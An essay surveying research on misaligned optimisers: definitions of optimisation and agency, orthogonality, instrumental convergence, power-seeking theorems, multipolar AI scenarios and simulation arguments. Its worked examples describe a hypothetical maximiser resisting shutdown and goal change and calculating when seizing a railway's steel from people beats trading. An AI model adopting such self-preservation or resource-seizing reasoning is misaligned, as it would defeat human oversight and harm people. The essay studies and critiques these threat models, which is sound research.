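# Misaligned optimisers: single agents or interacting systems

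## Optimisers, agents and misalignment

A misaligned optimiser is a system that reliably pushes the world towards outcomes that people would reject. People who worry about advanced AI picture one in two ways. In the older picture, a single machine far more capable than its makers has the sole goal of maximising the number of paperclips, and it turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* (2023), an entry on the forum LessWrong, calls this the canonical thought experiment about AI destroying humanity without malice. In the other picture, firms and governments hand one job after another to AI systems because they would otherwise lose out to rivals, until the economy no longer serves people. Nobody chooses this result, and no machine needs to have it as a goal. The computer scientist David Duvenaud discusses an outcome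 of this kind under the name "gradual disempowerment" in an interview with Robert Wiblin.

People who disagree about whether the automated economy should cause as much alarm as the paperclip machine often use the word "optimiser" differently, and the answer depends partly on what counts as one.

### What counts as optimising

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without referring to minds. Under this definition, an optimising system is a physical system that tends to move into a small set of target configurations, T, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction B. It must still tend to reach T if something disturbs it on the way, as long as the disturbance leaves it inside B.

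One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1.0 and corrects it a little at a time. If someone overwrites the guess in memory halfway through with a somewhat different number, the program takes more or fewer steps but still arrives at 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer. Billiard balls fail Flint's test because moving one ball while the others are rolling changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap also fails because it keeps water in the bottle but does not return spilt water to it, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

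Flint analyses a ball in a valley, which behaves like a ball in a bowl. The definition also applies to a thermostat, natural selection and a chess program.

| System | Target set | Basin | Recovers from | Fails when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball in a bowl | Ball at the bottom | Ball anywhere inside the bowl | A nudge | The ball goes over the rim |
| Thermostat, heater and room | Temperatures near the setting | Any temperature the heater can correct | An open window | The heater breaks |
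| Natural selection on a planet | Living things in a roughly stable balance | Any arrangement of matter that includes life | A change of climate | Life dies out |
| Chess program and opponent | Positions where the opponent is checkmated | Positions the program can win from | Unexpected replies | The opponent is much stronger |

The entry for natural selection is the shakiest. It follows a comment under Flint's essay in which Aryeh Englander relayed the views of a colleague at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. She pointed out that living things can settle into many different equilibria, so it goes too far to say that evolution optimised for intelligence; it reached one equilibrium in which intelligence happened to arise. The philosopher Samir Okasha goes further in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, where, according to Robert Wilson's review, he finds no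 theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness. Selection does produce well-adapted organisms in many cases, which is probably enough to call it an optimiser, but its target is much vaguer than a thermostat's.

A common complaint is that this definition is too broad, because it includes any system with an attractor (a set of states it settles into). *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization", since people care about optimisation that is surprising or impressive. Flint replies that optimisation comes in degrees. A barrier can stop the ball from rolling to the bottom of the valley, but if the valley also contains a good enough robot whose goal is to get the ball there, the robot lifts it over the barrier. Both systems have the same target, but the one with the robot withstands many more kinds of interference.

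Flint also argues that some optimising systems have no part that does the optimising. A tree grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, but no identifiable part of it directs that growth.

### Which optimisers are agents

An agent is a system with goals and a model of the world that chooses actions for their expected results. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) similarly requires that the system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. The ball has neither goals nor a model. The thermostat has a set temperature, but it only reacts to the reading and predicts nothing. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes the same distinction, since a system can correct disturbances and return to its attractor without anticipating anything. Natural selection does not look ahead either, as Bourrat and Barron point out in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological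 organization* (2026). Of these examples, only the chess program is an agent, and only within the game. It represents the board, works out what may follow each move and picks one that leads towards mate.

Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agents by behaviour alone and counts a chess AI as one because it pursues checkmate whatever the opponent does. By that standard, the thermostat is arguably an agent too. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose an experimental test: an agent would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock blocking a pipe fails, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices for profit passes, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had changed. The installed thermostat fails, because it would operate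 as before if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The trained policy, once frozen, is generally not an agent, but the training process is. By that reasoning, natural selection looks like an agent too, since a population would evolve different traits if those traits had different effects on survival. I would not read much into this, or rely on a definition to settle the argument about economies.

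Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices the observer makes. They find such a choice in each of four conditions of agency: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behaviour that adapts in pursuit of that goal. For example, even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° fits the description "has the goal of 20°", and ruling that out takes some extra principle about which goals are meaningful. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One leading measure is based on how well the hypothesis that a system is maximising something predicts its behaviour, and it assumes that no other agent's decisions affect what the system gains. With two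 mice in a maze, each watching the other, the calculation quickly becomes intractable. If these critics are right, the dispute over whether a market is "really" an agent may have no answer. It is easier to find out what a system reliably brings about and what would stop it.

A fixed objective is a goal that a system keeps whatever it learns and however its circumstances change, like that of the imagined paperclip machine. Flint uses the term retargetability for how easily outsiders can alter a system's goal. Changing a few memory cells gives a robot a new destination, but no microscopic change will send a ball to a different part of the valley.

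A system is misaligned if it works towards outcomes that the people it serves or affects would reject. These may be different people. For example, a program that sells a lender's worst loans serves the lender well but harms the borrowers, so calling a system misaligned is not very informative unless we specify whose wishes it works against. A misaligned system doesn't have to be malicious or even have a mind. A thermostat, for instance, is misaligned with the children in a nursery if it is set to forty degrees.

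### Selecting and planning

Flint's definition doesn't specify how a system finds its target. Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, distinguishes two ways. In selection, variants arise, and those that do well in the world persist or multiply. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic this way, because the susceptible ones die. In planning, which Douglas calls predictive optimisation, something predicts the results of possible actions and acts on the prediction, as a hacker does when he gets into a secure system by working out where it is weak.

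Planning and selection produce behaviour that responds differently to new conditions. A planner can pursue its goal in an unfamiliar setting to the extent that its model of the world is still accurate. Selection leaves behind habits that worked before, and these generalise poorly. For example, humans evolved drives that once helped them leave descendants, but now they use contraceptives and eat enough ice cream to damage their hearts. Selection can also produce behaviour that nobody intended. Douglas thinks political extremists are often right that a system is suspiciously well set up to hurt them, but wrong to infer that somebody designed it that way. The opposite mistake is to find no planner and conclude that little optimisation has taken place, when selection may have been discarding alternatives for generations.

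Douglas's division is blurry. One reader of his post doubted that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, counts as selection, since it involves no population of competing candidates. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides the subject differently. It defines selection as trying out options and scoring them, which includes the search inside a chess program. Control means steering along the only path available, as a heat-seeking missile does. A chess program is then a controller with a selection process inside it. Douglas's division suits the debate about economies better, because there the testing happens in the world itself.

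Selection and planning can also produce each other. Evolution produced people who plan, and an economist who argues for free markets is planning for a process of selection. A modern economy involves both, since managers make plans and competition removes many of those whose plans fail. This limits the comparison with evolution, because natural selection depends on useful mutations occurring, while selection among firms acts on strategies that intelligent people, or AI systems, have already thought through.

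### One power or several

A world is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power and multipolar if several do. *Multipolar Scenarios* (2024), another LessWrong entry, cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the idea of a future in which no single AI or agent takes over.

In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein model how one AI might prevail over its rivals. In their model, the first powerful AI attacks potential rivals as soon as it can. It wins if A < L + D, where A is the time it needs to prepare an attack, D is the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence, and L is the time by which the second AI trails the first. If the attack takes about 30 days to prepare, the defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the second AI almost always survives. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, the second AI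 almost never survives.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think several AIs would be safer than one. If one in ten AIs shares human values, a single winner has a ten per cent chance of sharing them, while a large population will almost certainly contain some allies, and people might keep influence through coalitions with them. They also see a danger in negative-sum competition, meaning rivalry that leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. A long war between AIs could kill people who had no part in it. Their thought experiment assumes that an AI with good values remains free to act on them, but Douglas expects that the selective pressures that already drive much of civilisation could co-opt AI systems.

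Polarity is separate from agency. A multipolar world may contain many capable agents, each with its own plan, and still produce an overall result that none of them planned. Andrew Critch's imagined "production web" of automated companies is an example.

### Three questions

The choice between single agents and interacting systems bundles together three questions:

1. Can a system without a planner optimise at all?
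2. Can it do so against human interests?
3. Would it be as hard to stop as a capable agent?

The main positions differ mostly over harm to people and over stopping it. It is fairly easy to accept that optimisation can happen without a planner. The ball in the bowl is a trivial example, and natural selection is a more impressive one. Such a system doesn't need a designer either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of the field of mathematics, which emerged from the interactions of its parts and came to operate as if pursuing a goal, the production of new mathematics. These examples don't establish that an economy has a target narrow enough to worry about.

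One commenter on Douglas's post suggests that political and economic environments may contain their own optimising forces, which are liable to be "misaligned by default" because they are inhuman. Douglas gives only a little weight to the usual reply, that such an outcome won't happen because nobody wants it. Much depends on whether the people and firms in the system can refuse to go along, and on what they would lose by refusing.

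The robot in the valley shows why a planner can be hard to stop. It can get round a barrier, and a more capable planner could foresee the barrier and prevent anyone from building it. Selection can't foresee anything, but it may have no off switch, much as a tree has no single part that a gardener can disable to stop its growth. The planners inside a selection process may also resist interference for reasons of their own.

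## What a single capable optimiser would do

Writers who expect the danger to come from one planner rely on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have a goal that people find worthless. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal gives such a machine reasons to keep running, become more capable and take things that people need. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) names both theses in *The Superintelligent Will*.

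### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any final goal could in principle be combined with more or less any level of intelligence. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine with this skill could spend eternity counting grains of sand, even if it understood that people think this is silly. A common objection is that a brilliant machine would realise the goal was silly, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require it to. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

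The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked, though he expects a simple goal to be easier to build in than human-like values.

People have drawn two lessons from the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The lesson is to be careful what you ask for. Eliezer Yudkowsky also used the example early on, but has since said that he meant something else, according to a historical note in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. In his version, the builders try to give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely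 arbitrary to humans. Researchers call Bostrom's case a failure of outer alignment and Yudkowsky's a failure of inner alignment. Better wording might prevent the first but not the second, because a system could develop a different goal during training even if the builders worded theirs perfectly.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a sceptical review, summarises their argument roughly as saying that people can treat an advanced AI as though it had desires, that its needs will conflict with humanity's, and that it will be able to eliminate humans. The reviewer has no doubt that a crafty AI bent on destruction could succeed, but questions whether we should reason about software as though it had preferences.

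### Why different goals lead to the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example is a robot that only plays chess.

Suppose a machine ranks possible futures by the number of paperclips in them. It chooses the action with the highest expected number, which it calculates by multiplying the number of paperclips in each possible result by that result's probability and adding the products. It owns 100 tonnes of steel, and each tonne is enough for a million paperclips.

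The machine will make 100 million paperclips if it keeps running and none if people switch it off today. It therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown, although its goal doesn't mention survival. Omohundro (2016) makes the same point in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* with a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play when it is off, so it should try to stay on. Survival matters only as a means to the goal, however. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself and move between bodies, so a particular machine may have little reason to protect itself if something else will carry on with its goal.

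Now suppose the programmers want to convert the machine to making staples. It would survive and work just as hard, but the future would again contain no paperclips. Since the machine judges the proposal by its current goal, it rates conversion as badly as shutdown. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the milder case of a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goal, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom originally used this argument to reassure people that an initially friendly superintelligence won't deliberately make itself unfriendly. He limited it to systems with a clearly identifiable top goal, which humans may not have.

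In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on his paper, Omohundro lists three cases in which a system might change its goal. It might have an odd goal that refers to its own stored goal. It might delete part of a goal that takes up too much storage. Or it might adopt a taste for revenge and reveal it to its opponents, so that they believe its threats. Bostrom adds that an agent might come to value keeping its promises for their own sake so that others will make deals with it. The cases involving threats and promises depend on other agents, so the argument for an unchanging goal is strongest for a machine with no rivals or partners to influence.

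Greater ability helps in a similar way. If the machine spends 10 tonnes of steel on equipment that halves the steel in each paperclip, the remaining 90 tonnes make 180 million paperclips instead of 100 million. Improvements to the machine's own software are even more attractive because they help with everything it does afterwards. Omohundro doubts that barriers would prevent this, because a system that could not edit its own code might build another program to do the forbidden computation. But more intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain.

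The case of resources matters most for people. Suppose a nearby railway contains 900 tonnes of steel. The machine can leave it alone and make 100 million paperclips. It can work for people, buy another 200 tonnes of steel from them, and make 300 million. Or it can try to take the railway. If it succeeds, it uses up 50 tonnes of steel in the attempt and makes 950 million paperclips. If it fails, people shut it down before it has made any.

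| Chance that taking the railway works | Leave it alone | Trade | Take it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100 million | 300 million | 47.5 million |
| 20% | 100 million | 300 million | 190 million |
| 90% | 100 million | 300 million | 855 million |

At 90 per cent, taking the railway is by far the best option. At 20 per cent, it is better than leaving the railway alone but worse than trade. It becomes better than trade at about 32 per cent. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, warns against comparing a strategy only with doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket will get you to San Francisco, but that isn't a reason to buy it if another seller charges $400.

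The machine in the example is indifferent to the passengers. Suppose instead that it places some value on the railway's survival, measured in paperclips, and that the railway survives a failed attempt. Because the gain from taking the railway is so large, a machine with a 90 per cent chance of success will still take it unless it values the railway's survival at more than about 617 million paperclips.

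Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. An agent that cared only about its home planet might still collect matter from elsewhere, to build defences or to run computers that work out how best to use the planet. Once it could build probes that copy themselves, a single successful launch would be enough for it to expand across much of the observable universe. He adds that in a world with several powers, competitors may have claimed the resources already. He also says that uncertainty about whether other superintelligences exist complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands, partly because the agent might suspect it is living in a simulation.

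This reasoning also answers part of the complaint that computers don't want anything. Arbital points out that airline passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they have a special urge to buy tickets. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish defends its pawns tenaciously, without anything like human passion, because it searches for moves that lead to a win. The argument applies to any system that selects its actions by their results, whether or not it has feelings about them. The reviewer's objection still stands for systems that don't select actions this way. Whether today's models do is a matter for experiment, and Salib and Goldstein, in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), think language models differ from the systems imagined in the classic arguments.

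### A universe made of bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument about resources into mathematics. Their universe consists of n regions, each in some state. At every step the agent picks an action for each region, and the resources it assigns there determine which actions are available. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility, the number it maximises, is the sum of a separate score for the final state of each region:

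U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show when it will act in such a region anyway. They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that gives back whatever resources it ties up and yields some new ones along the way. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but eventually return more.

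If a cheap lunch is available in region i and uses only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan extracts resources from i. This result is weak because an equally good plan may leave the region untouched. The stronger theorem adds the condition that the resources from i let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no additional resources. Every optimal plan then extracts resources from i. A further theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. If the states of i differ in value by at most Δuᵢ and the gain elsewhere is greater than Δuᵢ, every optimal plan still extracts resources from i. The railway worth less than 617 million paperclips is roughly such a case, with some risk added.

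Their example is a universe where every region is a row of m bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X means burnt. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently destroys the bit. Turning a 0 into a 1, or the reverse, uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

In an example with two regions of four bits each, the agent cares about region A, which starts as 0000, and is indifferent to region H, where the humans live. If it stays out of H, it has to burn bits in A for energy, and can at best burn two and turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all four bits in H instead, it can turn A into 1111, which doubles its score from two to four. In general, if the other regions contain at least m zeros, every optimal plan burns all the bits in H or all but one.

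Giving the agent some concern for H doesn't necessarily help the inhabitants. The agent then turns bits there into 1s or burns them for use elsewhere, and leaves at most one 0. People who wanted their region to read 0110 would not get it either way.

These theorems follow easily from their assumptions, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, so the assumptions matter more than the proofs. The agent must find the best plan among all feasible ones, which in practice would require something close to omniscience. It stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model handles the agent's own survival only clumsily. The regions don't interact except through the agent's resources. Other agents can appear only as part of an environment whose responses the agent can predict, so the model describes a lone powerful agent well but not a contest between equals.

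In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what would be optimal under most goals. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They defined a state's power as roughly the average score an optimal agent could achieve from there, across many possible reward functions.

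Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a hall with three doors, each leading to a room where it can stay for ever. The rewards for the four resting places are drawn at random from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that cares about its long-run average reward avoids shutdown under three quarters of the possible reward functions. With 99 rooms, the share rises to 99 per cent. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments with a suitable symmetry, where one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus further options. When the rewards are shuffled among the states, at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

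This result assumes that the agent knows its environment, can see which state it is in and behaves optimally. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later replaced optimality with a kind of retargetability, which is related to Flint's idea. In their version, if changing a system's parameters can redirect it to many different outcomes, most settings direct it towards the larger set of options. Neither result requires the agent to control anyone, and in the hall with three doors it gains power by not shutting down.

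### How far the results reach

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would tend to preserve those desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to prefer options that leave more choices open later and options that leave less to chance. He found no bias towards the other items on the list, including resource acquisition, and concluded that the tendencies he did find support a forecast of catastrophe only weakly at best.

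Defenders can reply that Gallow's method leaves out too much about the physical world. Arbital argues that an agent will want every joule of energy if, for each plan it could follow, a slightly better plan uses one more joule. This plausibly holds for making paperclips, making diamonds and building a happy galactic civilisation. It even holds for keeping a single button pressed, since one more star's worth of energy could make the fortress around the button a little safer. Arbital proposes that a strategy counts as convergent if it suits at least 90 per cent of simple goals, but the test is whether this looks true on reflection, and nobody has done the count. The reply therefore rests on a reasonable but unproven judgement about physics and goals.

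David Thorstad raises a different objection in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), which is that an agent can have reason to gain some power without having reason to gain so much that humanity loses control of its future. An agent that avoids shutdown or rents another computer confirms instrumental convergence but threatens hardly anyone. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent strips resources from the region where people live, because it maximises without limit and nobody can resist it. Thorstad's objection is therefore compatible with the claim that an unopposed maximiser indifferent to people would be very dangerous, but it counts against treating the theorems as evidence that AI developers will build one.

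*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but objects to the paperclip story's assumption that a stupid goal would stay fixed while the machine reflected on everything else. The usual answer is that a machine judging by its present goal has no reason to adopt another. This works if the machine's goal is already clearly defined and separate from its beliefs. If a system has many half-formed aims, they might change a good deal as it works out what they are, and the result wouldn't necessarily be kinder to people.

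### Goals that can be satisfied

Bostrom argues that even a machine that wanted only 32 paperclips could never be quite sure it had made 32 that met the specification. It might therefore go on checking, and gathering resources to check with, for as long as nothing else had higher expected utility. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about an AI that only wants a particular car to be red. It could spend energy confirming the colour and defending the car against anyone who might paint it blue. They expect real AIs to have many goals, and argue that a single goal that can't be fully satisfied would be enough to make the rest of the universe useful to an AI.

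The reply assumes that checking takes almost no resources. If the machine also places some value on leaving the world undisturbed, the thousandth inspection is no longer worth making. Arbital accepts that an agent with a bounded task and a penalty for side effects would probably take only what it needed, but adds that engineers would have to build it that way deliberately. Yudkowsky makes two further arguments in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). First, a lazy AI might find that building a successor that isn't lazy takes the least effort. Second, if OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another, and if OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen start-ups would continue. The second argument is mostly about competition between firms, not what one agent would do, so even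 the case for a single dangerous optimiser relies here on several interacting organisations.

A superintelligence would need a reason to leave Earth alone, even if it gave up very little by doing so. Some people hope it would spare Earth because there is so much to take elsewhere. Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that had enclosed the Sun would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy it collected by letting sunlight through to Earth. The same proportion of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, but you can't count on him to send it to you.

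Trade might give a capable optimiser a reason to cooperate with weaker agents. By the law of comparative advantage, a country that is better at producing everything still gains by trading with a weaker one. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the time a country needs to produce its hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25, and cuts its less productive neighbour's time from 50 hours to 45. But the law only shows that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than taking the neighbour's land. Horses were still sent to the glue factory once cars arrived. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion in their model, where an agent cooperates only as long as it gains more by cooperating than by using force.

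If Earth is worth less than a billionth of what the AI has, though, a very slight concern for people might be enough to spare it. In their theorem about an agent that cares somewhat, the agent is certain to take from the region only if its concern is smaller than the gain. Yudkowsky grants that Arnault could spend the $77 if he wanted to. *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore treats as central the claim that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. Much of the pessimism depends on that claim, which is about the results of training and doesn't follow from instrumental convergence.

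### Superior ability as a separate premise

Real planners also have to find their plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems don't establish when an agent with limited knowledge and computing power would start to strip its surroundings of resources, but they expect a sufficiently powerful one to do so if it could work out how. That condition matters because if a planner is no better than its opponents, its best available plan will usually involve getting along with them.

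In *Non-superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal* (2023), Jessica Taylor borrows a story from the blogger Mencius Moldbug about Fnargl, an alien who comes to Earth for a thousand years to collect gold and cares about nothing else. No weapon can hurt him, and he can kill anyone by snapping his fingers. Fnargl gets the most gold by running a normal economy and taxing it at rates people know in advance. If he sent everyone to the gold mines, nobody would be left to make the miners' food and shovels, or the mechanical diggers that would help them dig more. He also wants fair courts, because people produce less when they are quarrelling or afraid of being killed.

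Taylor doesn't accept the whole story, because Fnargl depends on people for information and they have reasons to deceive him. She also thinks Moldbug exaggerates how well Fnargl's interests match ours. But she finds the same pattern in real institutions that pursue goals of little direct human value. Bitcoin rewards people for solving pointless puzzles and has led them to build computing hardware with other uses. Number theorists pursue results that are rarely useful in themselves, and produced RSA encryption along the way.

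A paperclip maximiser of ordinary ability would therefore probably behave like an ordinary business. It would buy wire, honour contracts and obey the law whenever breaking it would yield fewer paperclips. This is the machine in the top row of the table, which has a 5 per cent chance of taking the railway and the same goal as the machine in the bottom row. Instrumental convergence predicts good behaviour from the first machine and theft from the second, so the forecast of catastrophe must also assume that the machine is much more capable than those who might stop it. One reader of Taylor's essay added that when agents with different values use the same means, the differences are hard to notice until one side can overpower the other. Bostrom likewise warns that years of cooperation would be poor evidence of safety if the machine cooperated only because it had to.

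Taylor thinks a superintelligence would no longer need human help and would have reason to limit what people could do, since they might compete with it for resources. She thinks worries about automation partly reflect the same fear, that profit-maximising companies could stop depending on people. In the railway example, the machine trades until its chance of successfully taking the steel reaches about 32 per cent. If people no longer have any steel to sell it, that threshold falls to about 11 per cent, even though the machine is no better at taking things.

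## Why such an optimiser might simulate other civilisations

In the railway example, the machine knows how likely it is to beat the people who might stop it. A maximiser spreading through space would know much less about whoever it might meet. In *Our Reality* (2025), James Miller and Alexey Turchin argue that it would try to find out by simulating species like ours in the period just before they build a superintelligence. They also conclude that we are probably in one of these simulations. That conclusion needs several extra assumptions, and someone could reject it while accepting their account of why a maximiser would run the simulations.

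### Learning about rivals before meeting them

Miller and Turchin assume that humans are likely to create something like a paperclip maximiser. They also assume that humans are a fairly typical technological species, so other species have probably created one too. Each maximiser would expand, because more resources help with almost any goal, and some would eventually meet.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model civilisations that expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. Humans seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe, which would make sense if such civilisations will soon fill it and leave no room for latecomers. They estimate that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

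A maximiser expecting such neighbours would want to know what they value and how strong they are. There are far too many possible superintelligences to consider each one. Miller and Turchin think that evolution produces a much narrower range of minds, so it makes sense to simulate evolved species and see what they build. After many runs, the maximiser could estimate how common each kind of rival is. It would run more simulations of species that arise early, because their machines have longer to expand and the maximiser is therefore more likely to meet them.

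The investor and programmer Jaan Tallinn described a similar search in his talk *Why Now?* (2012). In his version, superintelligences want to communicate but are too far apart for signals to be practical, so each simulates the others and talks to the copies. To avoid computing the same past twice, a simulator would run one history to the end, go back a step and try a slightly different continuation, then go back two steps, and so on. The branches multiply towards the end, so a large share of the simulated moments would come shortly before a superintelligence appears.

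Miller and Turchin expect their simulator to stop the simulation before the superintelligence inside it is running. A simulated superintelligence might find a way to harm the real universe, and similar machines outside might regard simulating one as a hostile act. *The Alien Simulation Meme Doesn't Make Sense* raises the same danger as an objection, since an AI inside the simulation could guess that it was simulated and try to talk to whoever was watching. Stopping early reduces this risk, but the simulator also learns less. One commenter on Miller and Turchin's post compared stopping early to studying human psychology by looking at the single-celled organisms humans evolved from.

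### What the answer would be worth

The results could help the maximiser decide how much of its resources to devote to military capacity. Suppose it is certain to meet one rival. Defences would use 10 per cent of its resources and stop any attack, but without them a hostile rival would take half its resources. It should build defences if the rival is more than 20 per cent likely to be hostile.

Now suppose the maximiser doesn't know whether that chance is 5 per cent or 60 per cent, and thinks the two equally likely. Its overall estimate is 32.5 per cent, so it builds the defences and loses 10 per cent of its resources. If it could find out first, it would build them only if the chance were 60 per cent. At 5 per cent, it would leave them out and expect to lose 2.5 per cent. Its average loss would fall from 10 per cent to 6.25 per cent, so the information is worth up to 3.75 per cent of its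 resources, or 3,750 galaxies if it owns 100,000.

Simulations would probably take far fewer resources. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that simulating every human mind in history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so even the higher figure would take a millionth of its capacity for one second. But simulations would still be useless if their results couldn't change a decision. If the chance of hostility were above 20 per cent in both cases, the maximiser would build the defences anyway.

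It might also gain from trade. Miller and Turchin suggest that superintelligences could avoid destructive conflicts, and begin to trade, before they meet, if each could infer the other's values. Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) considers an extreme case called acausal trade, in which AIs that never communicate do things for one another because each predicts what the others will do. He imagines an AI that wants distant AIs to build a "cookie", such as a small data file, and gives them some influence over its behaviour in return. The others have to guess which file it wants, but a superintelligence could easily make a septillion different files. Bostrom adds that a paperclip maximiser might not gain from such trades, perhaps because it values only the paperclips it has made itself.

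The guesses may also be wrong. *What can we say about the cosmic host?* (2026), an essay on how advanced civilisations might come to share norms, warns that very different civilisations may reason about decisions differently, which would make their models of one another unreliable. An optimiser that simulated a rival's makers could learn where the rival's values came from and still not know how it bargains.

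A maximiser might also care about its reputation with other civilisations. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (2025) proposes a message asking other civilisations to treat an AI more favourably if it has treated its creators well. If many civilisations followed such a rule, a maximiser would want to know about it before deciding what to do with its own creators.

### From the motive to our own situation

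None of this implies that we live in a simulation. To reach that conclusion, Miller and Turchin also need the simulations to contain conscious people who greatly outnumber unsimulated people in similar circumstances. They then need an anthropic step, an inference from facts about which observers exist to a conclusion about which of them we are.

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive long enough to run many simulations of people like their ancestors, almost none of the survivors want to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. If there are on average R simulated histories for each real one, with similar numbers of people in each, then R/(R + 1) of all those people are simulated. If R is 1,000, the share is 99.9 per cent.

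The anthropic step is what Bostrom calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and nothing we know indicates which group we belong to, we should think there is a probability x that we do too. He compares this to knowing that 30 per cent of the population carries a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If you haven't been tested, you should think there is a 30 per cent chance that you carry it.

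Miller and Turchin's main addition is a reason to run the simulations. Bostrom suggests that advanced civilisations might find them scientifically worthless or ban them as cruel. But a maximiser preparing to meet rivals would have a practical use for simulations and wouldn't care about the suffering. This changed the mind of one reader who had never found simulation arguments plausible.

They also list many features of the world that their theory would explain, including that we seem to live just before superintelligence arrives. Some of these are weak evidence. For example, they cite both the complexity of the world and the simplicity of its physical laws, but admit that the simplicity counts against their point about complexity.

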